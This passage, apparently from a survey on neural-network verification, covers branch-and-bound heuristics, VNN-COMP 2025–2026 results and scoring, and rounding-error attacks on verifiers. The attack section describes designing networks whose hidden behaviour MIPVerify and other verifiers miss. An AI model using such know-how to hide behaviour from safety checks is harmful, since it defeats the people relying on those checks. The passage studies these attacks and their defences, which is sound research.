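Of the eight combinations of signs, only the closed one violates this inequality. The network may well produce that combination for some inputs, but none of those inputs is a counterexample, so the search can ignore the combination everywhere. The cut also helps in cases where the verifier has not yet split these neurons, because it restricts fractional values of δ. In the example network, closing the case z1 ≤ 0 produces the cut δ1 ≥ 1, which means that any counterexample must have the first neuron active.

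Cuts on fewer neurons are much more useful. A cut on three neurons excludes an eighth of all combinations of neuron states, while a cut on 20 excludes about one in a million. A case deep in the search usually closes because of a few of its splits, but the simplest cut includes them all.

### Clipping the input region

A verifier normally computes the limits l and u for the hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuses them for every case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, note that updating them throughout the search would tighten every relaxation but take too long. In one of their examples, recomputing the limits for a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons can take ten seconds per case.

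The method uses linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. These come from splits and from the condition that a counterexample must violate the specification. In the example network, the first bound was f ≥ 0.5 − x1, and a counterexample must have f ≤ 0. Every counterexample therefore has x1 ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can clip off the left three quarters of the square.

Over the remaining rectangle, z1 and z2 each range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line becomes a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and

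```
f ≥ 2.5 - 0.8·(z1 + z2) - 0.8 = 1.7 - 1.6·x1
```

This is at least 0.1, because x1 is at most 1. The rectangle contains no counterexample, and the first bound excluded the rest of the square, so the specification holds without any splits. This result does not contradict the theorem of Salman and colleagues, which applies to fixed l and u.

Zhou and colleagues call this version *relaxed clipping*, because it shrinks the region to a smaller box even when the inequality cuts off a slanted corner. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds in the example where full recomputation took ten. The other version, *complete clipping*, uses the slanted inequality itself to tighten the limits of individual neurons, with a multiplier like β. For a single inequality, the verifier can find the best multiplier without gradient steps. The bound is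 piecewise linear in β, and the pieces meet where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, so the verifier only needs to compare those points. In the earlier example with x1 ≤ 0, the pieces meet at β = 1.

With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report 96% fewer cases on the best benchmark, so typical savings are smaller. The method also verified more properties on the competition's benchmarks.

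### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the margin doubles the work and gains little. Trying every split in advance would be too slow, so verifiers rely on rules of thumb. Davis and colleagues describe the two main ones. BaBSR scores each unstable neuron using a quick estimate of how much a split would improve the bound. FSB, the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses those scores to make a shortlist, then tries each split on the list and computes the new bounds.

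Li and colleagues proposed a splitting rule based on why the current bound failed. It runs the real network on the input where the linear lower bound is lowest. If the network gives a wrong answer there, the search ends. If not, the relaxation must be too loose at that input, and the rule scores each neuron by the gap between its upper line and the true ReLU there, multiplied by the neuron's coefficient in the bound. The example network's first bound, 0.5 − x1, is lowest along the whole edge x1 = 1, and the rule happens to pick the corner (1, −1). There, z1 = 0 and the upper line allows a1 to be 1 instead of 0, while a2 is exact, so the rule splits on z1.

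By comparison, the width of a neuron's interval can be a poor guide to which neuron to split. In an example by Li and colleagues, one neuron has limits of −2 and 18 and another has limits of −4 and 4. At the critical input, z is 8 for the first and 0 for the second. The upper line is too high by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow one removes twice the error.

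The rule ignores errors in the lower line, since adjusting α can already reduce those. This choice matters. When Li and colleagues counted both errors, the average number of branches on their base CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855, on queries that both versions solved. Their comparison with the existing rules gave these averages per query:

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
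| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

A few hard queries account for the fall from 1,699 branches to 8, since the median for BaBSR was only 1. The reduction saved about a quarter of the running time. The new rule had a lower median time than FSB on all four networks but a lower average time on only one, because it is quick on typical queries but sometimes very slow on hard ones.

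Davis and colleagues instead spent more effort on each choice. Their *lookahead* rule simulates two levels of splits instead of one, but only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below it. In Marabou, the score is based on how many other neurons become stable in each half. It is higher for balanced splits, because a lopsided split leaves one half almost as hard as the original problem. With a and b such neurons in the two halves, the score is a·b/(a + b + 1), so five and five score 2.3 while nine and one score 0.8.

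Lookahead raised the number of queries that Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, but the number hardly changed on the larger MNIST networks. The overhead slowed easy queries, one of which went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looks one level ahead. Average times on queries that needed splitting fell by 8% to 22%, and lookahead solved just two more queries across six networks.

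### Learning from trial splits, and skipping cases

Trial splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole problem. If a neuron is active in both halves of a split, it is active everywhere, and the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues used such facts in Marabou but thought them unsound in α,β-CROWN, because its bounds can become looser after a split. This happens because narrowing the interval for z can switch the lower line from a ≥ 0 to a ≥ z, the same jump that makes linear bounds hard to train with.

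A looser bound is still valid, however. Davis and Wu proved that such facts are sound whenever the bounding method is, and used them in both tools. Before the search begins, their method tries each unstable neuron in both states. It records the states that no counterexample can have, and implications such as "if neuron 3 is active, neuron 7 is inactive". A SAT solver then uses these records to discard cases and remove unnecessary neurons from cuts.

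On the example network, the trials leave only one case to check. Setting z1 ≤ 0 gives f ≥ 0.5, and so does setting z2 ≤ 0, so any counterexample must have both neurons active. In that case f = 2.5 − 2·x1, which is also at least 0.5, so there is no counterexample.

Davis and Wu compared their method with the versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learn cuts. With a limit of 20 minutes per specification, Marabou proved 124 ACAS Xu specifications, up from 99. It also proved 137 MNIST specifications, up from 102. For α,β-CROWN, the average number of cases on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the number of proofs rose only from 95 to 97. On TinyImageNet, the average number of cases rose from 1,684 to 1,763, and α,β-CROWN proved four more specifications. Those extra proofs may explain the increase if they were among the harder ones.

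*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by computing bounds for only some of the cases along a path of successive splits. The lower bound on the margin usually rises along such a path until it passes zero, which proves the case. The paper's tool, BMiner, estimates how many splits this will take and applies several at once. If the bound starts at −1 and reaches −0.6 after two splits, a straight line through the two values reaches zero after five, so BMiner next computes the bound after five splits. It then finds the exact crossing point by binary search and returns to the branches it skipped.

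The shortcut works best if splits rarely loosen the bound. Ren and colleagues checked this on α,β-CROWN's searches. On four of five networks, more than 97% of the paths had no split that loosened the bound. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four hidden layers, this was true of 72% of the paths, though most individual splits tightened the bound. A split that loosens the bound can slow BMiner but cannot produce a wrong proof, because BMiner closes a case only on a valid positive bound.

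Across 500 queries, BMiner took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, but up to 16.7% more in the worst case. It also certified nine more queries. These tests ran on a machine with eight processor cores. Skipping cases may save less time on a graphics processor, which bounds many cases in one batch.

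## The verification competition and the size of network that can be verified

The published results for Reluplex, MIPVerify and α,β-CROWN come from different networks, machines and time limits, which makes them hard to compare. Since 2020 the annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run the field's tools on a common set of problems. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances (an instance is one network with one specification and one time limit):

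| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
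| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. The last column includes refutations whose counterexample was missing or did not work, which explains Agate's total. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples.

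Vibecheck is a newcomer. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, write it over two months. It combines mostly familiar techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, MILP solving and case splitting on a graphics processor. It solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and never splits the problem into cases. It still solved 46% of the instances, but most of those were refutations. It found barely a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, so splitting matters mainly for proofs.

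### Rules and scoring

The competition uses ONNX, a common file format, for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks had budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours. The organisers correct for each tool's start-up time and give no extra credit for answering faster within the limit.

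A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh hundreds of correct ones. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points and a score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place overall. α,β-CROWN gave its single wrong answer on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It solved 59 of the 60 instances there but finished behind Vibecheck, which solved 53.

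The organisers do not check proofs. They count a "proved" answer as correct unless somebody produces a working counterexample, or they already know the right answer and use it. A tool can therefore get credit for proofs without covering every input. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes near the most promising samples, and reports "proved" if the range it has found contains no violation. This is a thorough attack, and its developer openly describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 1,122 proofs in 2025 and 204 in 2026. Its 2025 total was higher than PyRAT's 1,074, although PyRAT computes bounds that cover every input. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

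Other features of the competition affect how well its results apply to new problems. Tool teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Many teams also tune their tools for individual benchmarks, so someone who runs a tool with default settings on a new network may get worse results.

### Counterexamples that failed on another machine

The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, with 2,575 instances solved, and NeuralSAT second, with 2,437. SobolBox gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT five and CORA two.

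That year the organisers first noticed that replaying the same counterexample on different hardware could give a different output because of rounding. An input that violated the specification on the tool's machine sometimes satisfied it on the machine that checked the answers.

They responded by scoring the competition twice. One ranking accepted a counterexample only if it broke the specification exactly on replay, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Under the exact rule, NNV came fifth with 796.4 points and nnenum sixth with 740.3. With the tolerance, the two tools changed places, with nnenum scoring 740.8 and NNV 697.3.

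The tolerance also reduced SobolBox's accepted proofs from 1,122 to 740 and NeuralSAT's from 1,382 to 1,370, while α,β-CROWN kept all 1,493. The counts probably fell because each counterexample accepted under the tolerance turned every "proved" answer for the same instance into an error.

A result counted as such an error may be correct. Suppose the constant in the example network is 2.0000005 instead of 2.5. The minimum margin is then 0.0000005, so the specification is true and a verifier can prove it. But the margin at the point (1, 0) is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, so that point counts as a counterexample under the tolerance. A tolerance effectively replaces the specification with a slightly stricter one, which may be false when the original is true.

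For 2026 the organisers separated exact counterexamples from near misses. The input must now lie exactly inside the region, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output on a CPU. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample counts and overrules any claim of a proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses points. In the example, the tool that offered (1, 0) and the tool that proved the specification would both score.

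Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run is a floating-point calculation, so a correct proof about the real-number network can still be judged wrong because of a counterexample that exists only in that run. The replay also uses the processor of the machine type the team chose, so the result in a borderline case could in principle still depend on that choice.

### How large a network

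The benchmarks below include the largest networks of 2026, along with some small ones that proved difficult. "Solved" includes both proofs and refutations.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region and property | Most solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all of them; same label | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN, image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | small ranges of distance and noise; estimate near the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
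| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | square from −2 to 2; output on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys, networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | input intervals; bounded error, or larger output for larger input | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to an image; same label | 178 of 200 |
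| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to an image; same label | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, networks with mostly ±1 weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | ℓ∞ radius 1 to 15; same label | 36 of 45, none proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ radius 1/255; same label | 123 of 200, or 200 by ACT |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | rings of flight states; controller stays stable | 80 of 80 |

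The number of parameters predicts very little about whether a network can be verified. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters. But some of these specifications let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Proving 18 selected specifications also doesn't show how robust VGG-16 is on ordinary photographs.

The cGAN and lattice networks are also large, but the cGAN networks have only five inputs and the lattice networks only two. A verifier can therefore split their input regions into small boxes, as with the strips in the example network.

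The controller for a small drone has just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true specifications. PyRAT and NNV found most of the 12 counterexamples but no proofs.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they use more kinds of nonlinear steps. The competition's two transformers have only two and three layers, use a simpler form of normalisation than usual, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the instances left after its team had removed the images that simple linear bounds could easily verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

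ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances, which would be a remarkable advance. But nobody knows the right answers for this benchmark, and its proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools because they removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its claim still set the maximum score for this one, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of a perfect total.

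Even making a network wider can outrun a verifier. Kaulen trained six seven-layer convolutional networks with the mixed loss MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for two of them on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
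| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network may look less robust only because the verifier left more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. Kaulen turned a sample of these problems into a competition benchmark of 60 instances, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time. The best tool solved 38 of the 60.

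### Language models and billion-parameter classifiers

The competition's benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, which has two networks. One has to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point in space. Each specification is built from generated rewordings of a sentence, and requires the network to give the same class to every point in the smallest box that contains them. The winning tools proved 418 of these specifications and refuted 662.

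Each network has about 4,000 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

In the 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues trained small, single-layer transformers on a toy task, picking the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. These bounds apply to the average over all possible inputs, so unlike robustness, they allow some wrong answers. Running every input through the network would give the exact accuracy, but the researchers wanted a shorter proof, and finding one required understanding how the network computes its answer. The bounds were looser where that understanding was incomplete.

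Some image classifiers with billions of parameters can be verified using a *Lipschitz bound*, a number K such that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d changes the margin by at most K·d. An input with margin m is then robust within a distance of m/K. In the example network, the first layer stretches distances by √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the final sum adds at most another factor of √2, so K = 2. With a margin of 2.5 at the centre, the network is robust within 1.25. This radius happens to be exact, because f reaches zero at (1.25, 0). But the corners of the square are 1.41 from the centre, so this bound alone does not prove the original specification.

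Once K is known, a certificate takes only one run of the network. In LipNeXt, a 2026 design for image classifiers, no layer can stretch distances. Its largest versions have between one and two billion parameters. Each certificate proves that the label stays the same within a small ℓ2 ball around one image. The method needs a network designed this way from the start, so it doesn't help with existing language models.

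Those models are also much larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the competition.

### Robustness and safety

Even a faster verifier would be useful only if it proved useful properties. MetaRoom, another 2026 benchmark, uses networks that recognise objects from a robot's camera. Its regions cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances, but a robot's camera makes much larger movements than these.

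A larger region is not always better, because it may include images that a person would label differently. For MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the region of ℓ∞ radius 0.5 around every image contains the same uniform grey square. No classifier can be robust at that radius for both a 3 and a 7, since it would have to give the grey square both labels. A counterexample of this kind is not evidence of a fault in the network. The same issue arose with the ballot classifiers.

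Some benchmarks test more meaningful changes to the input. One uses a second network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit and requires the classifier to recognise them all. The guarantee covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

Specifications for control systems come closest to safety in the ordinary sense. In the cersyve benchmark, the verifier must determine whether a system that starts in a safe state always remains in one, for every state within given limits. The benchmark's networks therefore include the controller, the safety constraints and a model of how the system moves, and have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The drone benchmark is similar, but it uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so a proof of stability applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

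In their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying this scheme to advanced AI. They say a safe system needs a mathematical *world model* of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. They want proof because a capable system might behave well in every test and badly later, though they also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

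In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that such a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. Nobody has a model of the human body or a society precise enough to support strong guarantees, or the measurements such a model would need. The objection is strong against guarantees for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. It is weaker where the physics is well understood. Another 2026 benchmark covers networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. Verifiers must determine whether the networks' worst violations of the grid's physical and operating limits stay within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances, on networks with at most 680,000 parameters.

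## Rounding errors that made exact verifiers wrong

The competition's organisers count a proof as correct until somebody produces a counterexample. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers exploited rounding errors to find counterexamples to the proofs of respected verifiers. They mainly targeted complete verifiers, whose answers are exact in theory.

### Two places where rounding enters

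Rounding can invalidate a certificate during the verifier's calculation or later, when the network runs. The example network's minimum margin over the square is its constant minus 2, so it shows both effects when the constant is close to 2.

Suppose the constant is 2.00000001. The minimum margin is 10⁻⁸, so the specification is true and an exact verifier will prove it. A machine that uses 32-bit numbers rounds the constant to 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 × 2⁻²⁴, it also rounds a1 up, as described in the first section, and subtracting a1 and then a2 gives about −6 × 10⁻⁸. The error is seven times the true margin, and the deployed network gives the wrong class. In this failure, *execution rounding*, the verifier's certificate is correct for the real-number network but false for the deployed one.

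Now suppose the constant is 1.99999999. The minimum margin is −10⁻⁸, so the specification is false. If the verifier's calculation is too high by 10⁻⁷, it finds a minimum of 9 × 10⁻⁸ and reports "proved". This error, called *verifier rounding*, makes the answer wrong even for the real-number network.

Rounding errors can arise in the verifier's own calculations and in the network's. A verifier that calculates with exact fractions avoids only the first kind, and Murray found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified tool of this sort. MIPVerify is exposed to both kinds, since its solver works in 64 bits with tolerances of around 10⁻⁶ and the networks usually run in 32 bits.

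### Ordinary networks and borderline images

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT attacked MIPVerify in their 2021 conference paper *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using adversarial examples and an extra loss term that keeps ReLUs stable, and did not tamper with the weights. The MNIST network was provably robust on 94.63% of images at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% at radius 2/255.

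For most of these images the minimum margin is far larger than any rounding error, so Jia and Rinard had to create borderline cases. They darkened a certified image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor, until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Darkening it by less than 10⁻⁷ more would have made verification fail.

Such images exist because a network without rounding is continuous, so the minimum margin over the box around an image changes gradually as the image does. If the margin goes from positive to negative, it must pass through values smaller than the rounding error.

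Sliding the square in the example network has the same effect. With the constant back at 2.5 and the centre at (t, 0), the minimum margin is 0.5 − 2t for t ≥ 0. At t = 0.2499999 it is 2 × 10⁻⁷. The decision boundary, f = 0, is the line x1 = 1.25 in this part of the plane, so the centre is 1.0000001 away from it, just over the permitted radius of 1. A borderline input is therefore one whose distance from the boundary barely exceeds the radius, so the permitted point with the smallest margin lies almost on the boundary.

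Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify to find that neighbour. They then made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of it, keeping those that lowered the margin on the deployed network. This works because rounding makes a deployed network's output fluctuate slightly. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores moved irregularly even though no ReLU changed state.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, because each way rounds differently. The table gives the number of false certificates found, out of 32 images in each cell:

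| Method of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, "implicit" matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it accounts for 32 of the 82. In many of the failed attempts, the solver ran out of time before it found a point close enough to the boundary. The search succeeded in all 35 attempts where the starting margin on the deployed network was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the deployed network misclassified the starting point before any random changes.

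The success rate of about a quarter applies to specially prepared images, so it doesn't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong in ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of rounding, because it only checks whether a certificate is false on the deployed network.

Jia and Rinard then tried the incomplete verifier CROWN on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the borderline versions, so it issued no false certificates there. Its loose bounds protected it from rounding errors. In the example network at t = 0.2499999, linear bounds without splitting put the minimum margin at about −0.875, when the true value is 2 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 10⁻⁷ is too small to make that bound positive. A complete verifier loses this protection because it keeps splitting until the gap between the bound and the true value is gone.

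A network's designer can remove this accidental protection. Linear bounds are exact if every ReLU is stable over the region, because there is nothing to relax. Jia and Rinard built a small network with this property. CROWN certified it, but they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

### A network designed to mislead the solver

In those experiments, the margins that decided the results were mostly tiny. But Zombori and colleagues designed networks for which MIPVerify's answer was wrong by the largest possible amount.

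They exploited the way rounding can erase a small number added to a very large one. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 unless the program adds the 1 last.

One part of their network depends on a small term of this kind. The deployed network adds it after the large terms have cancelled, so it is not lost, just as it would not be in exact arithmetic. A MILP solver rearranges sums by its own rules, and in the experiments it lost the term, so it analysed a network in which that part never switches on. The error comes only from the verifier's rounding, since the deployed network and the real-number network agree.

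Zombori and colleagues generated 8,500 variants of a small network and used MIPVerify to search the whole input range of each for a counterexample. Every variant had one, but MIPVerify found none, whether it ran with Gurobi, CPLEX (another commercial solver) or GLPK. The weights in these networks are conspicuously large, but versions without such weights also produced wrong results with all three solvers in nearly every trial, so screening for large weights isn't a dependable way to detect such networks.

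They also added the mechanism to a real classifier, the small convolutional MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an exact error of 4.38% at radius 0.1. The altered network classifies the test images as accurately as before, but a particular small change to an image, well within the radius, makes it switch to a different class. Every test image is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example. MIPVerify still computed an error of 4.38%, although the true error is 100%.

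Two standard attacks did better than the proof, finding adversarial examples for more than 30% and more than 90% of the images. But when Zombori and colleagues changed the hidden behaviour to respond to a rarer kind of input, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as for the unaltered network. Running an attack alongside a verifier is an easy precaution, but a determined designer can get round it.

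Other verifiers besides MIPVerify also failed. In quick tests on the altered classifier, without any tuning, Neurify wrongly reported all 1,000 images it tried as safe, nnenum did so for 180 of 980, and RefinePoly for 33 of 980. Zombori and colleagues suspect that an ordinary bug contributed to Neurify's result, because some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. RefinePoly combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, whose linear bounds are meant to allow for rounding, so its errors probably come from the solver. ReluVal, which uses intervals, did not make this mistake, but it could process only the small network.

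### Changing the weights slightly

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed multiplying every weight by a random factor very close to 1 before verification, and they recommend factors within 10⁻⁹ of 1. The large terms then no longer cancel exactly. In their smallest case, these terms are about 2⁵⁴, and the random changes leave a remainder in the millions. A term of size 1 is negligible next to that remainder, so it no longer matters whether the solver loses the term.

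The remainder is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is positive, the hidden behaviour still works and the verifier can now detect it. If it is negative, the hidden behaviour is permanently off in the perturbed copy, so there is nothing for the verifier to detect.

Such a change has little effect on ordinary networks. The unaltered MNIST classifier kept the same accuracy, and MIPVerify gave the same answer for every test image. For a perturbed copy of the altered classifier in which the hidden behaviour still worked, MIPVerify revealed the problem on 98.3% of the images. Larger perturbations reduced this to 91.03% at 10⁻⁶ and 75.85% at 10⁻³.

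A single perturbation can thus miss the hidden behaviour about half the time. Ten independent perturbations would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand. Alternatively, an inspector could approve only the perturbed copy and require the supplier to deploy it. The defence was designed against one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. Giving the verifier higher precision would not rule out attacks either, because a designer could then make the network lose a term to rounding that the verifier keeps.

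### Certified radii that came out too large

Some verifiers return a *certified radius*, the largest distance from an input within which they can guarantee the class. If rounding makes this number too large, a counterexample may lie between the true radius and the computed one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched this gap for counterexamples in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*.

They began with linear classifiers, which give one answer if w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. For these the exact ℓ2 radius has a formula:

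```
R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂
```

With w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x = (1, 0), R is 1/√2, which has infinitely many digits. The nearest 64-bit number is slightly too large and the nearest 32-bit number slightly too small. Jin and colleagues found that the computed radius was too large about half the time. Their attack moves from the input straight towards the decision boundary, as far as the computed radius allows, and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the counterexample lay at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

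Measuring that distance involves rounding too. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. The lenient count accepts the distance that ordinary software computes, while the strict one uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. (Jia and Rinard had less trouble here, because an ℓ∞ distance needs only one subtraction per pixel and no sum.)

| Classifier and certificate | Success, lenient | Success, strict |
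|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, best of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, MILP solver | 15.8% | not tested |

For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues moved away from an unaltered test image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the predicted class changed, and measured the distance. They then ran the verifier to check whether the image was robust within exactly that distance, which it was not. On the ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, the MILP verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images as robust. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a far simpler network.

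These percentages need careful interpretation because the radius is chosen to be borderline for each image, although the test images are natural, unlike Jia and Rinard's darkened ones. Also, if software rounds the distance down, the supposed counterexample may lie just outside the region, and the certificate could be correct. The percentages for linear classifiers fall steeply from the lenient to the strict column, which suggests that this happens often, so the results for neural networks may be inflated as well.

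Jin and colleagues reject subtracting a small constant from every radius as a remedy, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. They produced errors of up to about 1,000 using inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths. Shrinking the radius by a tiny percentage would have been enough in that example, where the radius is roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 inputs. But a tiny percentage is not enough when large terms cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 3 − 2²⁴ comes out as 4 instead of 3, so a radius calculated from that sum would be a third too large.

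Their remedy is to do the whole calculation with outward-rounded intervals and report the lower end of the final interval as the radius. They prove that this radius never exceeds the true one if the original formula is sound in exact arithmetic. On random linear classifiers, the remedy reduced the attack's success rate to 0% under both counts. They did not test it on neural networks, and it addresses only rounding in the verifier.

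### Honest developers and hostile suppliers

Most of these failures hardly matter to a developer who trains a network in the usual way and then verifies it. Borderline inputs are rare. If minimum margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one certified image in a million would have a margin below 10⁻⁶. Murray searched ordinary test images at standard radii on three normally trained models and found no false certificates. When a false certificate does occur, the true radius may be 0.0999999 instead of 0.1, which is harmless because the choice of 0.1 was never that precise.

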